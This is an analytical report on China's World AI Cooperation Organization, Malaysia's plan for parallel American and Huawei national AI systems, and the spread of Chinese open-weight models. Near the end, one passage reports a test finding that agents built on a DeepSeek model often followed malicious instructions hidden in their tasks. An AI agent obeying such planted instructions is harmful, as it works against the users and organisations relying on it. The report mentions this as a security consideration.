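
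### What is binding, funded and working

The treaty takes effect once three states have ratified it. China's legislature approved it on 6 November 2026, and three days later the foreign ministry described China as the first state to do so, which left two more ratifications needed. The treaty of another Chinese-led body, the International Organization for Mediation, took effect faster, in 2025, about three months after the signing.

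Magliveras warns that starting with three members could turn the organisation into little more than a bilateral arrangement. Two members would form a quorum, and one vote could decide a matter if the other member abstained. The risk is probably temporary, since most signatories have little reason not to ratify, but a long delay would suggest that their interest was weak.

Once the treaty is in force, members' clearest obligation is to pay the annual contribution. A member must give at least a year's notice before leaving and pay what it owes. The treaty sets no common safety standard and no export limits. Officials involved in the project have stressed to Chinese media that membership will not affect cooperation with third parties or bring "unnecessary" restrictions, according to Yicai.

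No budget has been announced. Xi did make some promises at the conference, which Caixin Global summarises:

- 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years
- centres for applying AI, set up with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN)
- an AI system that warns of dangerous weather, for use in 30 countries

China's offer amounts to 1,000 training places a year. If they all went to the organisation's other 37 members, each would get about 27 a year, but Xi offered them to developing countries in general. Even 27 places could help a small ministry that has no AI specialists, but they would make little difference to Indonesia, which has more than 280 million people. At $20,000 a place, the whole programme would cost China only $100 million, less than half of what Washington intends to put into the Pax Silica Fund.

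The organisation is still being set up. SESEC reported after the July signings that the organisation had not yet settled its leadership, and in November the foreign ministry was still discussing preparations. China Policy's *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai* summarises a Chinese institute's claim that the organisation provides a dedicated fund for training and computing infrastructure. Magliveras's account of the treaty includes no such fund, so the claim is better read as a hope.

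### The Chinese case and its critics

Xi presented the organisation as a response to the "Global South", the poorer countries of Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). These countries have had little say in the G7's work on AI or in the EU's AI Act, although the Act can affect what their companies sell in Europe. The Chinese institute contrasts an organisation open to all with American export controls and small groups of rich countries, and argues that China shares its models without political conditions.

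This argument has some merit, since a ban like Washington's in June could not take a Chinese open-weight model away from Kenya. But Kenya can download one without joining any organization, so the argument supports open-weight models more than WAICO.

China's own rare earth controls weaken the argument further because they also apply to its partners. In September 2026, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning had to answer the charge that China "pulls up the ladder" behind it and hinders other developing countries. She replied that China builds ladders by providing affordable equipment and sharing its expertise (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 9, 2026*, 2026).

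Most critics worry about dependence on China. SESEC compares the organisation to China's Belt and Road Initiative and asks whether the organisation's openness will lead to real variety or to the adoption of Chinese standards in practice. Magliveras describes it as a project that one state devised and has so far carried out. He also cites a suggestion that China will use it to influence discussions at the UN.

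Both accounts could be true. A ministry in Zambia may get training it could not otherwise afford, and its staff may then choose the Chinese systems they learned on. American companies train foreign engineers for the same reason.

### Two memberships compared

Pax Silica and WAICO both aim to get many countries to work together on AI, but they ask different things of those countries. The population shares in the table are rough calculations from 2025 figures.

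| | Pax Silica | WAICO |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Non-binding declaration | Treaty, awaiting two more ratifications on 9 November |
| Members | 25 to 27 in recent counts, including the EU | 38 |
| How a state joins | Signs the declaration, usually after talks with Washington | Signs or accedes to the treaty; the council approves later applicants |
| Supply chain capacity | Strong in chip design, chipmaking equipment, memory and models; weak in refining | Strong in refining, minerals and open-weight models; weak in advanced chips |
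| Share of world population | About a third, more than half of it in India | About 40%, more than two-fifths of it in China |
| Obligations | None that are binding | Annual contributions, once the treaty is in force |
| Benefits | Planned $250 million fund, joint projects, a hope of easier access to American technology | Training, introductions to suppliers, a vote on the council |

The 37 members have about 3.3 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people, or 40 per cent. SESEC cites a higher Chinese estimate of nearly half.

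China has made a more formal commitment than the United States. Members of the World AI Cooperation Organization will vote, pay dues and have a written procedure for leaving, while the United States has avoided all three in its own group. The American group is more selective about technology, but neither group requires its members to supply anything to each other.

Kazakhstan is the only state on both lists. Zhaslan Madiyev, its minister for AI, signed the American declaration in Washington on 25 June, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). Three weeks later he signed the Chinese treaty in Shanghai. President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev then offered to host the Chinese organisation's office for Central Asia. Joining both groups fits Kazakhstan's long-standing policy of balancing its neighbours China and Russia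 by cultivating other powers.

Washington may not accept this for long. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan's Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) cites a Reuters report of 14 August that the State Department had drafted a warning letter to 35 signatories, the same number that ITIF (2026) counts for the American AI Opportunity Statement. The draft was undated, and Kazakhstan was still listed as a Pax Silica member in November. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the ten countries that signed the declaration that month. Kazakhstan was not among them, and none of the ten belongs to the Chinese organisation.

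The two groups are less like rival blocs than their small overlap suggests. Kenya has joined WAICO and also belongs, with the United States and Britain, to the international network for testing AI models. Seven of ASEAN's eleven members are in WAICO, while Singapore and the Philippines are in Pax Silica. Thailand, an American ally, is in neither, although its prime minister spoke at the Shanghai conference.

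No US treaty ally has joined WAICO, and neither has China's ally North Korea. India, Egypt and the UAE have also stayed out, although they belong to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China. India and the UAE chose Pax Silica instead, and both have more to offer in AI than most of the states that signed in Shanghai.

### How much AI capacity do China's members bring?

The organization's members other than China bring very little at most layers of the AI stack. China is the only member that produces advanced AI chips, the machines to make them or models close to the best. Much of the AI compute outside the United States and China is in Europe, Japan and the Gulf. SESEC also describes most members' technological capabilities as limited.

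Minerals are the main exception. Indonesia mines more than half the world's nickel, and Kazakhstan mines about two-fifths of the world's uranium. Brazil has large rare earth deposits, and Myanmar supplies heavy rare earth ores to Chinese refineries. Malaysia and Vietnam also assemble and test many chips, though mostly for foreign companies.

These resources would increase China's leverage only if their owners withheld them together. They have no agreement to do so, and most want more customers. Brazil and Kazakhstan sell minerals to Western buyers, and a Brazilian rare earth refinery would make China's controls less effective. Clayton and colleagues found that even the support of Russia and Iran would add very little to China's leverage over the United States. WAICO's other large members, such as Brazil and Indonesia, are less likely to take part in coercion.

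The World AI Cooperation Organization's members lack computing power, and China can't easily make up for it. At the conference, Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Manet, asked for wider access to advanced models and computing power. China can provide the models cheaply, but its own companies are short of chips. The claim that the organization's members bring little AI capacity is mostly right, so China will have to give much more than it receives in the early years.

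### Votes, markets and legitimacy

The opposing argument is that China benefits in ways that take longer to matter. The organization's 38 members have about a fifth of the votes in the UN General Assembly, where Dominica's vote counts as much as that of the United States. That is too few to pass a resolution, but a good start towards a majority.

China's partners have helped it in close votes before. In October 2022 the UN Human Rights Council voted 19 to 17, with 11 abstentions, against debating a report on China's treatment of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. China and countries that have since joined WAICO cast ten of the 19 votes against a debate and none of the 17 votes for one.

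Such support is not automatic. A week earlier, an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, had beaten a Russian candidate by 139 votes to 25 to lead the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, so many of China's partners must have voted for her. Russia's invasion of Ukraine hurt its candidate, but the result suggests that developing countries judge each question separately. They may be more willing to shield China from criticism than to adopt its technical rules.

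Excluding China, the members' markets have about 23 per cent of the world's population but only about 9 per cent of its economic output. Their share should grow. The UN projects that the populations of Ethiopia and Tanzania will rise by more than 60 per cent by 2050, and AI services may become cheap enough to reach many more of their citizens. The treaty does not require members to buy from Chinese companies, so those companies will benefit only if they win these customers.

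China has had early success in gaining legitimacy for the organisation. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing and called it a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. His attendance and remarks, along with the membership of democracies such as Brazil and South Africa, make it harder for Washington to dismiss the organisation as a club of dictatorships, although Russia, Iran and Belarus are also members. Guterres was also promoting the UN's own plans for AI, including a development fund, so his attendance did not commit the UN to working through the Chinese-led organisation.

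The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank shows that a more attractive Chinese offer can win over US allies. Xi proposed the bank in 2013, and it opened in 2016 with 57 founding members and $100 billion in capital. Britain, Germany, France, Australia and South Korea joined even though Washington had urged its allies to stay out. They expected contracts for their companies and a say in the bank's lending.

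WAICO has attracted none of those five countries. It has no comparable capital, and rich countries have little need for its training. A Chinese offer of reserved computing capacity could change that, at least for middle-income countries, but China would first need chips to spare.

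## Malaysia between American and Chinese AI offers

In July 2026 Malaysia signed the treaty founding China's World AI Cooperation Organization. Nine months earlier it had signed a trade agreement with the United States that would align its export controls with Washington's. It is now preparing to build two national AI systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese.

### Why both powers want Malaysia as a partner

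Malaysia packages and tests about 13 per cent of the world's chips. Intel opened a plant in Penang in 1972, and many American, European and Chinese companies followed. Malaysian factories package and test many of the power, networking and control chips that AI servers need, although the best AI processors mostly go to Taiwan for packaging. The Australian rare earth company Lynas also separates dysprosium at its Malaysian refinery.

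The data centre industry is newer. Singapore stopped approving most new data centres from 2019 to 2022 because they used a lot of electricity and land, so developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait. Malaysia approved more than 140 billion ringgit (about $34.5 billion) of data centre and cloud investment from 2021 to 2025, according to Xinhua's *Malaysia must go beyond mere AI adoption, develop technological solutions* (2026). Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle have together announced about $17 billion of investment in the country. ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok, is a major data centre customer in Johor.

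China has been Malaysia's largest trading partner since 2009. Their trade came to 484 billion ringgit in 2024, while The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns* reports 325 billion ringgit of trade with the United States. Malaysia's trade with the United States rose 39.6 per cent on a year earlier to 379 billion ringgit in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Star's *Malaysia-US trade rises despite additional tariffs, says Johari* (2026).

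### Nvidia chips and the re-export permit

Washington lets Malaysia buy Nvidia chips but wants it to stop them from reaching China. In early July 2025, Bloomberg reported that the Commerce Department was drafting limits on chip sales to Malaysia and Thailand. On 14 July, Malaysia's trade ministry began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. The ministry relied on a law that requires companies to give at least 30 days' notice if they know or suspect that someone will misuse the goods, which smugglers are unlikely to do.

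The permit also doesn't cover chips that stay in Malaysia. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown there with 60 hard drives holding 4,800 terabytes of data. They planned to use the data to train AI models on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips, and could then take the models home without exporting a chip. The American remote access rule of November 2026 is meant to limit such rentals.

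### The October 2025 trade agreement

President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry has published the text. The United States agreed to keep its "reciprocal" tariff on Malaysian goods at 19 per cent. Malaysia promised not to ban or limit rare earth exports to the United States, and to facilitate about $70 billion of investment there over ten years, a twentieth of what the UAE pledged.

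Malaysian critics objected most to Article 5.1. Under it, Malaysia must adopt a measure "with equivalent restrictive effect", or agree on a timetable, if Washington restricts imports from another country on economic or national security grounds and notifies Malaysia. For example, if the United States put a 50 per cent tariff on Chinese servers, the article, read literally, would oblige Malaysia to make them similarly expensive for its own data centres.

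The Malaysian government reads the article more narrowly. According to MITI, the article does not require Malaysia to follow American sanctions, and the two governments would have to hold discussions first. The wording partly supports this view, because the measure must address a "shared" concern and Malaysia could deny sharing a particular concern. But the agreement provides no court to settle the dispute, and Washington could respond with tariffs.

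Article 5.2 matters more for AI. Malaysia would have to align with all unilateral US export controls in force and prevent its companies from filling the supply gaps those controls create. It would also have to help restrict its citizens' and companies' dealings with firms on the American restricted list, which includes Huawei. In return, Washington "may" take this cooperation into account when it applies its own export controls, but it does not promise to supply chips. On paper, Malaysia accepted more American control over its exports than the Netherlands, a treaty ally, has been willing to accept.

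Oman Observer's *Trump opens Asia trip with trade deals* (2025) interprets the Malaysian agreement, and similar ones that Cambodia and Thailand made the same day, as support for Trump's effort to contain China. In November 2025, China's commerce ministry expressed "grave concerns" about parts of the Malaysian agreement.

The agreement is not yet in force. USTR's *The United States and Malaysia Reach an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* calls it legally binding, but it takes effect 60 days after the two governments confirm that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they choose another date. Five opposition MPs have challenged it in court, and in June the government asked the court to dismiss their case, according to The Star's *Anwar, govt apply to strike out MPs' suit over US tariff deal* (2026). In July Trade Minister Johari Ghani said the government would consult MPs before deciding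 whether to ratify, as The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026) reports. There was no report of ratification by early December.

Meanwhile, the US Supreme Court's ruling in February 2026 essentially voided Trump's reciprocal tariffs, including the one Malaysia had bargained over, and other tariffs replaced them (Yusof, 2026, *Why Malaysia’s 10% US tariff advantage may be short lived*).

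| Date | Additional US tariff on Malaysian goods | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 24%, announced | "Reciprocal" tariff |
| August 2025 | 19% | The same tariff, after negotiations |
| February 2026 | 10% | Temporary tariff on all countries |
| 24 July 2026 | 10% | Forced labour |
| Early 2027, if adopted | Up to 28% | Forced labour (10%) and excess production capacity (up to 18%) |

Johari told parliament that a total tariff of 28 per cent would breach the agreement's 19 per cent ceiling, according to Free Malaysia Today's *US tariff on Malaysian goods could reach 28%, says Johari* (2026). His legal case is weak because the ceiling applied to the reciprocal tariffs, and Article 7.4 lets either side add other tariffs to remedy unfair trade practices. Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026) reports that Washington is considering an even higher rate if it finds Malaysia's commitments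 under the agreement unsatisfactory. The agreement therefore gives Washington leverage even though it has not yet taken effect.

### Huawei's chips and training

On 19 May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would install 3,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI processors by 2026. Her office withdrew the statement the next day without explanation. The trade ministry then described the project as a private company's initiative, and Huawei said it had not sold Ascend chips in Malaysia. Six days before Teo's announcement, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Ascend chips anywhere could violate American export controls. It argued that Huawei had probably obtained them through unlicensed use of American technology.

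Huawei had trouble finding other foreign buyers. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that the company had offered a few thousand older Ascend 910B chips to potential customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand but had not completed a sale.

Malaysia returned to the idea in 2026, when the government was leaning towards Huawei chips for a 2-billion-ringgit (about $480 million) project to give it more control over national data, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Deccan Chronicle, *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) adds that the chip was the Ascend 910C, one of the chips covered by the American warning, and that no foreign government had openly chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones before. Malaysia had signed nothing by then. Huawei makes so few chips that a first government customer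 abroad would probably be worth more to it as advertising than as income.

Huawei also plans to train 30,000 Malaysians in AI and develop 200 local business partners over three years, according to Xinhua's *China-Malaysia partnership keeps AI goals on track, says official* (2026). The training target is six times the number of places President Xi promised to all developing countries over five years. However, it is a poor guide to quality, because a person who takes a short online course would count the same as one who trains in engineering for a year.

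Malaysian companies can use Chinese models without waiting for either government. Zetrix AI, for example, used DeepSeek's technology to build a chatbot for Muslim users, which it launched in August 2025.

### Two national AI systems

In late October 2026 Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Anwar to ask for American participation in the 2-billion-ringgit project, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026), another Bloomberg report. Rubio argued that Malaysia should make room for American companies in AI, just as it had made room for Huawei alongside the Swedish company Ericsson in its 5G mobile networks, 凤凰网 adds. He proposed a group led by IBM that included Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business.

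The White House announced on 18 November that an American consortium would build a "sovereign" cloud for the Malaysian government. The United States also indicated that it would provide $50 million in financing, technical help and training, according to Morningstar's *U.S. Offers $50 Million to Support Malaysia's Sovereign AI Cloud Initiative* (2026). Stan (2026) notes in *‘Whoever wins SI wins’* that several technology deals from Trump's Asian trip were intentions or offers rather than signed contracts.

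On 9 December Bloomberg reported that Malaysia was preparing two separate systems. Malaysian officials were unhappy with the American request but planned to accommodate it because of the money. According to 凤凰网, American limits on chip exports will not affect the US-backed system.

| | American offer | Chinese offer |
|---|---|---|
| National AI system | IBM-led group with Nvidia and Amazon | Probably Huawei; no contract reported |
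| Public money | $50 million | None announced |
| Training | Promised, without a published number | 30,000 people in three years, from Huawei |
| Best models | Mostly closed and run by their developers | Mostly open-weight |
| International group | Pax Silica, which Malaysia has not joined | World AI Cooperation Organization, which Malaysia helped to found |
| Main conditions | Controls on re-exports; export control alignment if the trade agreement takes effect | None published |

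The government originally planned to keep all its data, including classified material, on one platform. Officials now have to decide which data to put in each system and how the two will work together. Running both will be expensive because software written for Nvidia's chips needs changes to run well on Huawei's, and Malaysia will need engineers who know both. The $480 million budget was already small. At roughly $50,000 per chip, including the server, it would buy fewer than 10,000 of Nvidia's GB300s, with nothing left for buildings or staff.

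A second system is useful as a backup only if it can take over the first one's work. If the tax office kept its records and software only on the American system and Washington cut off support, the Chinese system could not process tax returns. Malaysia would be safer with copies of essential data on both systems and models that run on either, but security officials may be reluctant to put the same classified files on equipment from two rival powers.

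Malaysia's plan shows how far American policy on digital sovereignty has shifted. In June, Helberg, who launched Pax Silica, called digital sovereignty "backward and counterproductive", according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. Five months later, the United States was offering money for a Malaysian system with "sovereign" in its name.

### How widely Chinese open-weight models have spread

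Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the model-sharing site Hugging Face found that Chinese models had 17.1 per cent of downloads of new open models in the year to August 2025, while American models had 15.8 per cent. Downloads are a rough guide to use, since one automated system may download the same model thousands of times and a single downloaded copy may serve a million people.

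OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models, measures how much text each model processes. Chinese open-weight models' share of that text rose from about 1 per cent in late 2024 to nearly 30 per cent in some weeks of 2025. In mid-February 2026, Chinese models of all kinds processed more text there than American ones. Many of its customers are independent developers and start-ups, who care more about price than large companies do.

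Use also varies by region. In January 2026 Microsoft estimated DeepSeek's market share at 89 per cent in China, 56 per cent in Belarus, 49 per cent in Cuba and 43 per cent in Russia. Use of DeepSeek in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. American companies restrict their services or don't offer them in some of these markets. Microsoft's estimates also include people using DeepSeek's own chatbot, who depend on its servers just as ChatGPT users depend on OpenAI's.

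Price is a large part of DeepSeek's appeal. In late 2025 DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $0.42 per million tokens of output. OpenAI charged $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. A ministry that submitted a billion tokens of documents and received 200 million tokens of summaries would have paid DeepSeek $364 and OpenAI $3,250.

American companies find the models attractive too. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report naming Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs consider this a security risk and want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. Their findings make it harder for American diplomats to persuade Malaysia to avoid the same models.

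Saif Khan, a former adviser to the US commerce secretary, told Axios that the June ban on foreign access to two Anthropic models would lead much of the world to prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least in marginal cases. Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, compared China's approach to Huawei's earlier expansion because China can supply both models and the equipment to run them at little or no cost. Her comparison fits cloud services and networks better than AI chips, which China still lacks.

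### What a downloaded model protects against

When a Malaysian official uses a hosted model, each question goes to a server that the developer or a cloud company controls. That company can close the account, and its government can order it to do so, as Washington did in June. Hosting therefore lets a supplier interrupt service, although Rubio has told American diplomats to push back against talk of a "kill switch", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*.

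A downloaded model runs on the user's own machines and needs no connection to the developer. If DeepSeek and Alibaba stopped publishing new models, the ones already downloaded would keep working.

| Arrangement | Who could interrupt it | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Closed American model on the developer's servers | The developer or the US government | Within hours |
| Open-weight model on a rented foreign cloud | The cloud company or its home government | Within hours |
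| Open-weight model on Malaysian-owned Nvidia chips | The US government, by refusing replacements | Over several years |
| Open-weight model on Malaysian-owned Huawei chips | Huawei or Beijing, by refusing replacements and support | Over several years, or sooner if faults need Huawei's engineers |

The protection comes from having the files and the hardware, so an American open-weight model would provide it too. It weakens with time because chips fail, and a model that was good in 2026 may be inadequate by 2028 if its developer keeps later versions closed, as Alibaba has done with some of its strongest models. Huawei's hardware creates more dependence than a DeepSeek model does, because fewer outside engineers can maintain it or write software for it.

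A downloaded model can still have security flaws. In 2025 the American testing centre CAISI found that AI agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions hidden in their tasks as agents based on leading American models. Malaysia could reduce that risk with its own tests and safeguards, but this work would need some of the engineers it hopes to train.

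### What each side has gained

By offering $50 million, about a tenth of the budget, the United States has gained a place in a project that might have gone entirely to Huawei. It also has Malaysia's permit rule and an unratified promise to align export controls. It has not persuaded Malaysia to exclude Chinese technology or join Pax Silica. Ang (2025) observed in *Why Singapore is the only Southeast Asian country in Pax Silica* that the group began without Malaysia despite the country's investment in chips and data centres.

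China has gained Malaysia as a founding member of its AI organisation and may get its first openly declared foreign government customer for Huawei's AI chips. However, it has lost the chance to supply the whole national system. China made few public demands, perhaps because Malaysian companies already use Chinese models and trade with China.

Malaysia has gained from the competition. The report that it favoured Huawei came out in September, Rubio called in October and the American money came in November. The timing doesn't prove that the Huawei plan produced the offer, but it is hard to see why else Washington would have paid to join. Malaysia's 10 per cent tariff is also lower than the 12.5 per cent that Yusof reports for Thailand and the Philippines, both US treaty allies, and for Singapore, a founding member of Pax Silica.

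Wong Chun Wai's *Pax Silica: Malaysia's delicate balancing act* (2026) describes Malaysia as determined to stay neutral, though he expects this to be difficult. Staying neutral is already difficult. In the same month as the $50 million offer, Washington required chip licences for Malaysia and proposed the extra 18 per cent tariff. If the tariff applied to all of Malaysia's exports to the United States, which were worth 200 billion ringgit in 2024, it would come to 36 billion ringgit a year, or more than $8 billion. Exemptions would reduce that, but even a small fraction would exceed the American contribution to the AI project.

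Malaysians also disagree about how much the data centres help them. Aliran's *Is Malaysia an AI nation or just another AI landlord?* (2026) argues that countries advance by developing their own expertise, research and products. A foreign company's data centre brings construction work and rent but employs few people once it opens. By that standard, the training and the national systems may be worth more to Malaysia than another large data centre campus in Johor.

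### Comparison with the UAE and Kenya

The UAE has taken a similar approach with far more money. It sided with Washington on its largest AI projects but still lets Huawei and Alibaba operate in the country. Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, told Axios that the goal was "strategic autonomy through international collaboration with trusted partners". In September 2025, while the UAE was negotiating for American chips, an Emirati university and G42 released K2 Think, an open-weight model built on Alibaba's Qwen. Malaysia can't match the UAE's investment pledges, which may be why it relies more on competition between suppliers.

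Kenya, which belongs to both China's organisation and the international testing network, also does business with both Chinese and American companies. Huawei built its national data centre at Konza, near Nairobi, with Chinese financing. In 2024 Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion investment package that included a geothermal-powered data centre. The first phase would need 100 megawatts. The full site would need a gigawatt, about two-fifths of Kenya's peak demand of roughly 2,400 megawatts.

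Many countries work with both sides, but few have Malaysia's bargaining position. Kenya, for example, has no large chip industry and much less electricity for data centres than Malaysia. If it sought bids from Washington and Beijing for a national AI system, it would probably have to accept more of the supplier's terms.
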